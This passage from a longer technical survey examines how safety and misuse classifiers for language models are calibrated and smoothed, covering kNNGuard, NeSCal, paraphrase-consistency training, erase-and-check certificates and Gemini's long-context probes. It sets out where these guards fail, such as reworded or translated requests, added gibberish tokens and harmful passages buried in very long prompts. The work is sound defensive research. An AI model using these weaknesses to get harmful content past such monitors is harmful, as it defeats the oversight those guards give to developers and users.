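Requests about misuse can easily resemble pair C. Suppose one user asks why two cleaning products carry a warning against mixing them, and another asks about the same products in a way that hints at hurting someone. Their embeddings may be close because the requests share a subject and most of their words. A classifier labels both "harmless", with a confidence of 0.9 for the first and just over 0.5 for the second, and both figures are correct.

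Averaging gives both requests a confidence of about 0.7, which means a harm probability of about 0.3. A service that flags everything above 0.4 would flag the second request before averaging but not after. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would flag it again, but would flag the harmless question too. No threshold can separate two requests with equal scores, so averaging, unlike temperature scaling, can lower the AUROC.

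Horowitz and Gal do not discuss misuse, so this application is an inference from the theory. Their theorem also requires both requests to have the same predicted label, but the algebra still works if harm probabilities replace confidences, and then the labels need not match. If the true harm probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9 and the classifier outputs those values, averaging gives 0.5 for both and raises the sum of squared errors from 0 to 0.32. This loss is larger than in pair C and affects requests the classifier had already distinguished.

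NeSCal would probably do less damage than full averaging. It only penalises differences during training, and if both requests are in the training set with different labels, the cross-entropy term pushes their scores apart. The term can't do this for a new kind of harmful request, because that request isn't in the training set. Its closest training examples may be harmless requests on the same subject, and making the classifier more consistent across them could also make it more confident that the new request is harmless. Horowitz and Gal's experiments do not test this possibility.

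### Results on images, tables and text

Horowitz and Gal tested NeSCal in eleven settings, five with images, three with tabular data and three with text. None involved a misuse classifier. NeSCal lowered their main measure, average cross-entropy on test data, in all eleven settings compared with ordinary training. The reduction was 3.9–11.7% on images but only 0.4–1.3% on tabular data and text.

The table shows the three text settings and three of the image settings. The two middle columns describe neighbours just before the penalty begins.

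| Setting | Average JS divergence | Neighbours with the same predicted label | Reduction in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, 2 classes | 0.004 | 98.7% | 0.6% |
| Amazon reviews, 5 classes | 0.013 | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups, 20 classes | 0.027 | 74.8% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (ResNet-50) | 0.029 | 77.5% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs (WideResNet) | 0.202 | 67.3% | 11.7% |
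| Tiny-ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | 0.254 | 53.5% | 3.9% |

On the Amazon reviews, neighbours already had almost the same predictions, so there was little disagreement to remove. There was plenty of disagreement on Tiny-ImageNet, where only about half of the neighbours had the same predicted label, but some of it probably reflected real differences.

These two measures don't fully explain the differences in gains. 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, has almost the same values as CIFAR-10 in the table but gained far less. Horowitz and Gal suggest that the type of network matters. The image networks could change their internal features in response to the penalty, while the text classifiers used frozen word or sentence embeddings. If neighbours share an error that comes from the frozen features, making their predictions agree will not correct it.

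The two-class Amazon setting is the closest to a misuse classifier. Its classifier is a small network trained on frozen embeddings from RoBERTa, a language model, which makes it similar to a probe. NeSCal reduced the cross-entropy from 0.2254 to 0.2240, a change no larger than the variation between training runs. The ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.038, although after temperature scaling it was lower with NeSCal (0.020) than without it (0.027). MMCE, an older method that penalises calibration error directly, did much better, with a cross-entropy of 0.2025 and an ECE of 0.009 before any scaling. On this evidence, NeSCal is unlikely to help a probe or an embedding-based classifier much.

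The results on images are stronger, and some of them support the theory. After temperature scaling, NeSCal had the lowest cross-entropy of the eight training methods in seven of the eight image and tabular settings. The improvement depended on choosing the right neighbours. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50 network, the cross-entropy was 0.878 with ordinary training and 0.803 with NeSCal. Connecting examples at random gave 1.039 with the same λ and 0.879 with the penalty adjusted to the same initial size, neither of which improved on ordinary training.

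Horowitz and Gal also created artificial data to test the difference between pairs A and B. In one version, the classifier was overconfident in some regions and underconfident in others. NeSCal had a smaller calibration error than the best single temperature, even when they chose that temperature using the test data. In the other version, the classifier's confidence was off in the same direction everywhere, and NeSCal did worse than both temperature scaling and ordinary training.

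### Unreliable labels and rare classes

Misuse data often have disputed labels and few examples of some harms, and both could make smoothing less effective. Horowitz and Gal replaced 20% or 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels at random and trained two kinds of network on each version. NeSCal reduced the ECE in all four tests but improved cross-entropy and accuracy in only one. With 40% of the labels replaced, NeSCal lowered the ResNet-50's ECE from 0.160 to 0.097 but also lowered its accuracy from 61.0% to 57.0%. People don't disagree about harm at random, so the effect may be larger or smaller for a misuse classifier.

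The ECE can mislead even when the labels are clean, because strong smoothing can improve it while making the predictions less informative. When Horowitz and Gal chose the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50 settings by ECE instead of cross-entropy, the ECE fell from 0.040 to 0.025 but the cross-entropy rose from 0.803 to 0.871.

The tests with rare classes used versions of CIFAR-100 in which some classes had up to 100 times as many examples as others. NeSCal improved cross-entropy in three of the six tests and made it slightly worse for both networks at the most extreme imbalance. A rare class may have too few examples to fill a neighbourhood, so some of the neighbours belong to other classes. The few prompts about suicide and self-harm in the first Llama Guard's data could have the same problem.

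Smoothing had no consistent effect on how well low confidence identified unfamiliar inputs. Horowitz and Gal mixed each network's usual test photographs with pictures of house numbers, which the network had not seen in training. They then measured how often a familiar picture received higher confidence than an unfamiliar one (the AUROC). Smoothing raised the AUROC on Tiny-ImageNet and for both CIFAR-100 networks but lowered it for both CIFAR-10 networks, in one case from 0.900 to 0.877.

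## Scoring a request by its nearest labelled examples

kNNGuard averages the labels of a request's nearest stored examples instead of smoothing scores during training. Its 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples for a task form its bank. As with smoothing, averaging helps only if the neighbours deserve nearly the same label as the request.

### From 100 examples to one score

The guard puts an instruction before the text, asking a language model to classify it as on-topic or off-topic. It then records the model's activations at the last token in nine evenly spaced layers, as Ronchetti describes. In the two models Ronchetti tested, each layer gives a list of 2,560 numbers. The guard computes the lists for the 100 examples in advance, so a new request needs only one pass through the model.

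Some activations vary much more than others and would dominate a direct comparison. The guard therefore standardises each one by subtracting its mean over the bank and dividing by its standard deviation. If an activation has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in the bank, a value of 16 becomes 1.5. The guard then treats each list of activations as a vector, scales it to length 1, and computes the cosine distance between the request and every example. This distance is 0 for vectors that point in the same direction, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

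In each layer, the 13 nearest neighbours vote, and closer neighbours count for more:

s = Σᵢ (yᵢ / dᵢ) / Σᵢ (1 / dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the distance to neighbour i, and yᵢ is 1 for a rejected example and 0 for an allowed one. In a simplified case with three neighbours, one is a rejected example at a distance of 0.2 and two are allowed examples at 0.4 and 0.5. Their weights are 5, 2.5 and 2, so the risk score is 5/9.5 = 0.53. With equal weights it would be 0.33.

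The guard combines the nine layers' scores into a weighted average. A layer's weight depends on how well it separates the bank's allowed examples from its rejected ones, measured by the Fisher ratio J. J is the squared distance between the average allowed example and the average rejected one, divided by the spread of the examples around those averages. The weight is proportional to e^J, so a layer with a ratio of 1.5 counts 2.7 times as much as one with a ratio of 0.5.

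kNNGuard also computes a second score in the same way from sentence embeddings. These come from MiniLM, a small separate model that represents each text with 384 numbers. To combine the activation score with the embedding score, the guard measures how far each is from 0.5. If the two distances differ by more than 0.1, it uses only the score that is further from 0.5. An activation score of 0.53 and an embedding score of 0.20 therefore give a final score of 0.20. Otherwise, it averages the two scores, using their distances from 0.5 as weights. For example, 0.70 and 0.25 give (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.25) / 0.45 = 0.45.

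### Results on six tasks

Abdelfattah and colleagues report that kNNGuard matched or exceeded the F1 of fine-tuned guards across six tasks. The figures below come from a summary by Mindgard, a security company that did the research with Lancaster University. The error column shows the sum of the false positive rate and the share of harmful or off-topic prompts the guard missed.

| Guard | Average F1 | Summed error rates | Time per prompt |
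|---|---|---|---|
| kNNGuard | 87.4% | 26.3% | 47 ms |
| Llama Nemotron Topic Guard V1 | 82.7% | 44.2% | 126 ms |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 79.2% | 35.9% | 455 ms |

The averages cover different tasks, because the comparison includes each competing system only on the tasks relevant to it. kNNGuard did best at detecting whether a prompt belonged to a given subject. Abdelfattah and colleagues measured an F1 of 99.1% on instructions for code, 99.3% on code outputs and 95.3% on medical prompts. The other three tasks were general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection. If 87.4% is a plain average over the six tasks, kNNGuard's F1 on these three averages about 77%, slightly below Safety Guard V2's 79.2% on safety tasks. kNNGuard may therefore not have the higher F1 for detecting misuse, although it would still be faster.

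### Using distance to correct confidence

The vote weights neighbours only by their relative distances, so the three-neighbour example still scores 0.53 if its distances double to 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0. This can cause errors when the guard combines its activation and embedding scores. If 13 distant neighbours in one representation happen to share a label, that representation's score is exactly 0 or 1 and can override a score closer to 0.5 from the other.

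A guard could report a request's distance from its nearest labelled examples as a separate out-of-distribution score. Researchers have also used neighbours and their distances to correct a classifier's confidence or to judge whether its label is reliable. Researchers tested the methods described here on images and tabular data, not on misuse classifiers.

Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, propose density-aware calibration, which works like temperature scaling but with a different temperature for each input:

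S(x) = w₀ + Σₗ wₗ sₗ(x)

In this formula, sₗ(x) is the distance in layer l from the input to its k-th nearest training example, where k is fixed for each dataset (for instance, 50 for CIFAR-10). The method fits the weights on held-out labelled data and keeps the layer weights positive, so a greater distance always means a higher temperature. It then divides the logits by S(x).

Suppose the method uses one layer, with w₀ = 0.4 and w₁ = 3, and a request has a logit of −4. At a distance of 0.2, the temperature is 1 and the harm probability stays at 0.02. At a distance of 0.8, the temperature is 2.8 and the harm probability rises to 0.19. Two requests with the same logit can therefore get different probabilities. As with ordinary temperature scaling, though, the label never changes, so a harmful request that the classifier labels harmless stays below 0.5, however unfamiliar it is. The correction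 would also raise the harm probability of harmless but unfamiliar requests, such as the soup recipe in Welsh.

Tomani and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used clean pictures and pictures with 18 kinds of artificial corruption at five levels of severity. Adding density-aware calibration to temperature scaling lowered the average ECE in all 12 combinations of network and dataset, though by less than 0.001 in two of them. For one ImageNet network, DenseNet169, the ECE fell from 0.066 to 0.048.

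The gain was smaller for ViT-B, a transformer like most language models. Its average ECE was 0.038 with no correction, 0.042 with temperature scaling, and 0.038 when density-aware calibration was added to temperature scaling. Combining density-aware calibration with a more flexible form of temperature scaling reduced it to 0.033. Density-aware calibration also did little to separate familiar from unfamiliar objects. When Tomani and colleagues tested it on a mix of ImageNet pictures and photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes, it raised the AUROC of DenseNet169's confidence only from 0.849 to 0.855.

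LoRe, short for local recalibration, uses the classifier's record on similar inputs. Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, start with labelled examples on which the classifier had about the same confidence as on the new input. They replace that confidence with the classifier's accuracy on these examples, giving more weight to those nearby:

c′(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) · correctᵢ / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

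Here correctᵢ is 1 if the classifier labelled example i correctly and 0 otherwise. The weight K is e^(−d/γ), where d is the distance and γ sets how quickly the weights decline with distance. The result ranges from 0 to 1. A value below 0.5 means that a two-label classifier has mostly been wrong on similar inputs. Neither temperature scaling nor density-aware calibration can show this.

LoRe can unexpectedly give an input a higher confidence when it moves away from all the examples. Suppose that γ is 0.2 and the only comparable examples are at distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. If the classifier was right on the closest and wrong on the other two, the new confidence is 0.63. Doubling every distance raises it to 0.84, because the weights fall so quickly with distance that the closest example now has a larger share of the total.

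Where suitable examples exist, LoRe can correct errors that cancel out in an overall average. In the best-calibrated confidence group on ImageNet, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.006, but the average local gap was 0.041 because the classifier was overconfident about some kinds of picture and underconfident about others. Luo and colleagues also tested LoRe on photographs of faces, data on reoffending and data on American neighbourhoods. In the neighbourhood test, the classifier predicted whether crime was above the median, and they grouped neighbourhoods by their largest racial group. LoRe, which needed no group labels, reduced the worst calibration gap in any group from 0.588 to 0.351, compared with 0.423 for a separate temperature in each group.

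For a misuse classifier, languages or types of harm might replace these groups, but only if the labelled data include them. LoRe also has to compare each new input with the stored examples. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) proposes comparing the input with a small number of clusters instead, so the amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of examples.

The trust score leaves the confidence unchanged and measures how well the predicted label agrees with nearby examples. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim et al., 2018) defines it as the distance to the nearest other class divided by the distance to the predicted class. If a classifier labels the request in the three-neighbour example "harmless", the trust score is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A value below 1 means the request is closer to the other class, which is a reason to review it. Like kNNGuard's vote, the ratio stays the same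 if every distance doubles.

Before computing the ratio, the method can remove a chosen share of the examples in each class, starting with those in the sparsest areas, which may be outliers. On five small tabular datasets, the trust score identified both correct and incorrect labels better than the classifier's own confidence did. On images, where the networks' internal representations had up to 512 dimensions, Jiang and colleagues found little or no gain, and they describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative. The image results are discouraging for language models, whose activations have thousands of dimensions. Jiang and colleagues also found that the trust score's advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate.

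*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) trains a model to estimate a label's reliability from both the classifier's output and the input's neighbours.

### Long prompts and a bank of short examples

Ronchetti tested a short bank on longer prompts from Aegis 2.0. Averaged over Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, the activation score's AUROC fell from 0.742 on short prompts to 0.554 (95% confidence interval 0.501 to 0.601) on prompts above 1,000 tokens, which is barely better than chance. On the same long prompts, the embedding score still reached 0.785, but the combined score reached only 0.721.

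One cause is a shift in the activations as a text gets longer. Standardisation subtracts the average of the short examples, so it does not remove the shift. Suppose, in an invented example with two activations, that a short harmful prompt has the values (1, 0) and a short harmless one has (−1, 0), which point in opposite directions. If length adds 10 to the second activation, the long versions become (1, 10) and (−1, 10), which point in almost the same direction. With the two short prompts as the bank, the long harmful prompt scores 0.55 and the long harmless one 0.45. Without the shift, they would score close to 1 and 0. Other differences between prompts can easily hide a difference of 0.1.

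Ronchetti measured this shift on HaluBench, the collection used to test whether answers agree with source passages. For Qwen3.5-4B, the similarity between the average allowed example in the bank and the average allowed test input was 0.840 for short inputs, 0.179 for medium ones and 0.255 for long ones. Gemma showed the same pattern. Length cannot fully explain the shift, because similarity was lowest for medium inputs. The short bank came from only one of HaluBench's six datasets, so some of the shift may reflect a change of subject or format.

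Another cause is that the activation score depends on a single list of numbers, taken at the last token. In a prompt of several thousand tokens, one harmful passage may have little effect on that list.

The embedding score reflects only the first 256 tokens of a prompt, because MiniLM discards the rest. This mattered little on Aegis 2.0, where the harmful subject usually ran through the whole prompt. In the Qwen tests, embeddings of the first, middle and last 256 tokens gave similar AUROCs of 0.827, 0.834 and 0.808. But a harmful request placed after 256 tokens of harmless text would not affect the score.

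Ronchetti tried several changes that require no training. A mixed bank replaces half of the short examples with long ones. Length-matched banks keep 100 short examples in one bank and 100 long ones in another, and the guard uses one or the other depending on the request's token count. Qwen3-Embedding, a newer embedding model from Alibaba, can process the full prompt. Window pooling scores the text at every 256th token and averages the two highest scores, so a short harmful passage has more effect on the result. The table gives the AUROC on long Aegis prompts, and its last two rows add changes to the length-matched banks.

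| Version | Activation score | Embedding score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short bank | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| Mixed bank | 0.672 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| Length-matched banks | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| With Qwen3-Embedding | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| With Qwen3-Embedding and window pooling | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

Length-matched banks and window pooling together raised the activation score's AUROC from 0.554 to 0.828, but the best combined score, 0.886, came from length-matched banks with the original MiniLM embeddings and no pooling. The embedding score alone reached 0.894 in that version, so the language model's activations added nothing on long prompts. The mixed bank was almost as good on long prompts, but on short ones it lowered the combined AUROC from 0.810 to 0.791 with Qwen and from 0.746 to 0.700 with Gemma.

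AUROC measures only ranking, so these results don't show which threshold to use. Scores from the short and long banks may not be comparable, so each bank may need its own threshold. Window pooling could also cause more false alarms on longer texts, which have more chances to produce two high scores. If each harmless window independently has a 2% chance of a high score, the chance of at least two is 0.2% for four windows and 8% for 24.

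The same changes hardly helped on long HaluBench inputs, where the activation score's best AUROC was 0.607. The embedding score was close to chance at every length, even when the model could read the whole text. Two answers can cover the same subject in nearly the same words even though only one agrees with the source. Misuse that depends on how the parts of a request fit together, rather than on its subject, may be hard to detect with embeddings for the same reason.

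### Changing the policy by editing examples

A bank's main practical benefit is that developers can change what the guard blocks without retraining it. If a medical chatbot must stop answering questions about doses, they can add such questions to the rejected examples. Abdelfattah and colleagues built a 100-example bank in 7.95 seconds. With 13,854 prompts, building the bank took 6.89 minutes, while fine-tuning the same language model took 6.97 hours, even with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. These times do not include choosing and labelling the examples. *FORTRESS*, another guard that retrieves stored examples, also avoids fine-tuning, on the grounds that fine-tuned classifiers need constant retraining as attacks change.

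Adding one example of a new attack to the bank may still not be enough to block it. Suppose a similar request arrives at a distance of 0.2 from that example, and its other 12 neighbours are harmless and at a distance of 0.6. The new example has a weight of 5 and the others have a combined weight of 20, so the risk score is only 0.20. At a threshold of 0.5, the bank would need four examples of the attack at a distance of 0.2, which would raise the score to 0.57.

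The same arithmetic limits the damage from one mislabelled example. In this case, a wrong label on the closest neighbour changes a layer's score by 0.20, which matters only if the score is near the threshold. Using nine layers offers little protection, because the same example may be the closest neighbour in several of them. A wrong label also changes the Fisher ratios that set the layer weights. Using fewer neighbours would increase the effect of both a new example and a wrong label.

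A small bank also covers few types of misuse. Aegis 2.0 includes hate speech, violence, self-harm, harassment and regulated advice, among other subjects. If 50 rejected examples were divided equally among those five, there would be ten of each. At least three of the 13 nearest neighbours of a request about self-harm would then be allowed examples or rejected examples on other subjects.

Developers could look for mislabelled examples by checking which ones have different labels from their neighbours. The published software for the trust score includes such a filter, although Jiang and colleagues did not test it. Applied to a misuse classifier's labelled examples, the filter might also remove a correctly labelled example of a new attack whose closest neighbours are harmless requests on the same subject.

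## Smoothing over rewrites and over tokens

A guard that relies on stored examples has little evidence for scoring a request that resembles none of them. It can still smooth its score using the request alone, by combining the scores of several rewrites or of the request's tokens.

### Scoring several rewrites

Suppose a classifier gives a request for a fake bank message a harm probability of 0.03. A language model then writes four paraphrases of the request, and the classifier gives them 0.15, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85. The average of the five scores is 0.52, so a guard with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the request.

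A paraphrase should share the original request's correct label more often than a neighbour in a bank does, but the language model that writes it may change the meaning, for example by dropping the detail that made the request harmful. The classifier may also make the same mistake on every version, which averaging cannot correct. This is likely when the request's subject, and not just its wording, is unfamiliar.

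### Training a guard to score paraphrases alike

Developers can also train the guard to give paraphrases the same score, so that it needs no rewrites when in use. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) did this in *Guarding the Meaning* with six guard models that output the probability that a model's answer is safe. One guard gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41.

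Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model from Alibaba, wrote answers to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech. It then paraphrased each answer and judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested this judge on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs it accepted, 64% were close in meaning. Accepting only pairs with a probability of at least 0.98 raised this to 92%, but the judge then found only 6.5% of the true matches. Most generated paraphrases probably keep the meaning, so the judge may do better on them than on these pairs. Still, some published paraphrases are doubtful. For example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", which is a different instruction, and the untrained guard's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90.

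Training moves the scores of all the paraphrases of an answer towards a common target p̂, using the average distance from it as the loss:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂|

Pinneri and Louizos choose the training target according to how the paraphrases' scores are skewed, because a few high scores can pull up the mean. Suppose five paraphrases have safety scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.85 and 0.95. Training on their mean, 0.52, would teach the guard that the answer is safe, although the guard scored three of the five versions as unsafe. The method converts the scores to logits and uses the quartiles to measure the skew. If a few scores are unusually high, as here, the target is the 25th percentile, or 0.25. If a few are unusually low, it is the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th.

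The rule for unusually low scores is risky because a guard may detect a harmful answer only in its plainest wording. The low score for that wording may then be the only correct one, and training would raise it towards the others. The loss contains no labels that could prevent this. Like NeSCal's penalty, the loss would be zero for a guard that gave every answer the same score.

The table shows each guard before and after training with the skew-based target. Accuracy and ECE are measured on BeaverTails, a set of answers that people labelled for safety.

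| Guard model | Average flip rate | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 0.283 → 0.185 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 0.256 → 0.183 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 0.047 → 0.089 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 0.087 → 0.127 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 0.483 → 0.423 |
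| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 0.483 → 0.444 |
| Average | 36.1% → 14.9% | 66.3% → 67.9% | 0.273 → 0.242 |

The flip rate is the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite label. Pinneri and Louizos calculate it separately for answers with low, medium and high safety scores, then average the three rates without weighting them by group size. This averaging makes the improvement look larger than it is. Temperature scaling cannot change any label at a threshold of 0.5, yet it reduces the same average from 36.1% to 21.1% only by moving answers between groups.

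The flip rates are more informative when split at the 0.5 threshold. Among answers the guards labelled unsafe, the average flip rate fell from 68.1% to 44.7% after training, so nearly half of these answers still had a paraphrase that the guard would label safe. Among answers labelled safe, the rate rose from 1.6% to 2.6%, with increases for five of the six guards.

Accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points on average, which Pinneri and Louizos report as a relative gain of about 2.5%. Training towards the mean or the median instead lowered average accuracy. The mean often gave the lowest flip rates, but it did so by pushing scores up until some guards rated almost nothing as clearly unsafe.

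Calibration improved for four guards and got worse for both Granite models, which started with the lowest ECE. ECE fell most for Llama Guard 3 1B, by about 35%. Adding temperature scaling after training gave the lowest ECE for five of the six guards, including 0.120 for Llama Guard 3 1B. The exception was the smaller Granite model, whose ECE was 0.073 with both methods and 0.047 with neither.

Pinneri and Louizos also tested the guards on styles absent from the training data, such as legal language and pirate talk. Flips became rarer among answers with low safety scores for all six guards, but more common among answers with high safety scores for three of them, including the larger Granite model (from 18.9% to 26.9%). The tests did not cover new kinds of harm or deliberate attempts to evade the guards.

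### What a certificate covers

Tests on paraphrases reveal nothing certain about the paraphrases nobody tried. A certificate is a proof that a classifier's label stays the same under every change of a specified kind. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed a widely applicable one for images. Their method adds random noise with standard deviation σ to a picture many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p_A and the next most common has probability p_B, no change to the picture smaller than R can alter the result:

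R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.64. A change of size 1 is enough to move a single pixel value from its minimum to its maximum. Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of ImageNet pictures against changes smaller than 0.5, but for only 12% against changes smaller than 3.

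They also proved that the guarantee cannot extend beyond R without more information about the classifier, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same probabilities gives a different answer after the change. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later versions that use other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes.

A paraphrase can replace every token in a request, so it is not a small change in this sense. Developers could instead add the noise to the request's embedding, but the certificate would then cover only texts whose embeddings lie within R of the original's. The theorem gives no reason to expect a given paraphrase to be among them.

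*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a certificate for text against attacks that add tokens, often gibberish, to a harmful prompt so that a safety filter no longer recognises it. The method, erase-and-check, removes up to d tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

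Suppose an attacker adds five tokens to a harmful request. After five erasures, the filter checks the original request. If it flags that request, it must also flag the altered prompt, whichever five tokens the attacker chose. For attacks within the limit, the certified recall equals the filter's recall on unaltered harmful prompts. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, that recall was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, which Kumar and colleagues had fine-tuned on examples from the same collection.

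The certificate covers only added tokens. A user who rewords or translates the request replaces tokens, and erasing cannot restore the original. The certificate also does not help with kinds of misuse that the filter fails to recognise even in plain language.

It also doesn't cover false alarms, which become more likely with every version the filter checks. With up to 20 erased tokens, erase-and-check correctly passed 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT. That false positive rate of 2–3% would be far too high for a service that aims to refuse about 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

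### Combining the scores of tokens

Like HaloGuard 2.0, a probe that scores every token needs a rule for turning the scores into a decision. Consider its logits for two texts of 12 tokens. The first contains a brief harmful passage:

−3, −3, −3, −3, −3, −3, 2, 3, 2, 3, −3, −3

The second is harmless, but the probe makes a mistake on one token:

−3, −3, −3, −3, −3, 4, −3, −3, −3, −3, −3, −3

The table shows the combined logit for each text, with the harm probability in brackets.

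| Way of combining the logits | Brief harmful passage | One noisy token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −1.17 (0.24) | −2.42 (0.08) |
| Maximum | 3 (0.95) | 4 (0.98) |
| Highest mean of four tokens in a row | 2.5 (0.92) | −1.25 (0.22) |

At a threshold of 0.5, the mean misses the harmful passage because the eight harmless tokens outweigh it. The maximum flags both texts, and changing the threshold would not fix this because the harmless text has the higher maximum. The window average flags only the harmful text.

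The right window length depends on how long harmful passages tend to be. If only two tokens had a logit of 3 and the rest had −3, the best four-token window would average 0, which is the threshold. With a 16-token window, even four tokens at 3 would give an average of only −1.5.

### Smoothing while the probe learns

The probe in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ uses this kind of smoothing during training. At token t, Cunningham and colleagues average the logits of the last M tokens, with M = 16:

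z̄ₜ = (1/M) Σₖ zₜ₋ₖ, for k from 0 to M − 1

The probe must output a score at every token, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin identically and only one later turns harmful, ordinary cross-entropy would push the probe's score towards 0.5 throughout the shared opening, even though nothing in it is harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each token by how harmful the probe currently considers it:

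L = Σₜ wₜ × CE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

y is the label of the exchange, CE is the cross-entropy, σ is the sigmoid, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high logits. Both sums start at the first token with a full window. A very small τ puts nearly all the weight on the highest logit, and a very large τ weights every token equally. The probe uses τ = 1.

Suppose a harmful exchange has smoothed logits of −3, −3 and 2 at three points. The last point gets 98.7% of the weight, so the loss is 0.17, compared with 2.07 if all three counted equally. The probe can therefore score the harmless opening as harmless while adding little to the loss. If the same logits came from a harmless exchange, the weighted loss would be 2.10, compared with 0.74 under equal weights, because almost all the weight would fall on the false alarm. This matches deployment, where a single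 flag blocks the rest of the answer.

The weights are relative, so a harmful exchange that the probe misses completely still affects training. If every logit is −3, all tokens get equal weight and the loss is 3.05.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe with and without smoothing and weighting on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get Claude models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These people had contributed nothing to the training data. The researchers set each version's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and counted an attack as successful if the model gave a harmful answer without triggering a flag. The probe with neither smoothing nor weighting let the most attacks through. Adding either one reduced the success rate, and adding both reduced it most, to about 1.4% for the version that read every layer of the model.

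Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse, as did a loss based on the highest probability so far, which trains the probe on only one token at a time. These results support using smoothing against new attackers, but the exchanges covered the same subject as the training data and were no longer than 20,000 tokens.

### Google's probes and inputs of a million tokens

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes on much longer inputs. Their probes read activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and a few conversations, then tested them on requests surrounded by large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

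The probes differ in how they combine the tokens:

- The mean probe averages a score over all tokens.
- The moving-average probe updates a running score at each token, giving half the weight to the new token and half to the previous running score. It then takes the highest running score.
- The attention probe learns how important each token is and computes a weighted average. It does this several times in parallel, with separate learned weights, and adds up the results. Each parallel part is called a head.
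- MultiMax takes the highest-scoring token for each head and adds up these maximums.
- The rolling-window probe computes an attention-weighted average in every window of ten tokens and takes the highest.

A head of the rolling-window probe outputs maxₜ (Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ), where αⱼ is the importance of token j, vⱼ is its score, and the sums cover the ten tokens ending at token t.

Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold on separate validation data with no long prompts. The table gives the share of attacks each method missed and, in the third column, the share of long harmless prompts it flagged. The last two rows show, for comparison, an attention probe trained on long prompts and Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a guard model.

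| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| Moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 2.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 5.2% |
| Rolling window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.4% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 3.3% |
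| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 8.7% |

The mean fails on long prompts for the same reason as in the 12-token example. Attention has the same problem in a milder form. Suppose each token in a 20-token harmful passage gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. The passage gets 75% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.3% in a prompt of a million tokens.

MultiMax makes the opposite error on long prompts, which have more chances to contain a high-scoring token. With 20 heads instead of 10, it flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The moving average also reacts strongly to isolated tokens, since each new token has half the weight. In the second 12-token text above, the noisy token would raise the running score from about −2.9 to 0.5, which would trigger a flag at a threshold of 0.

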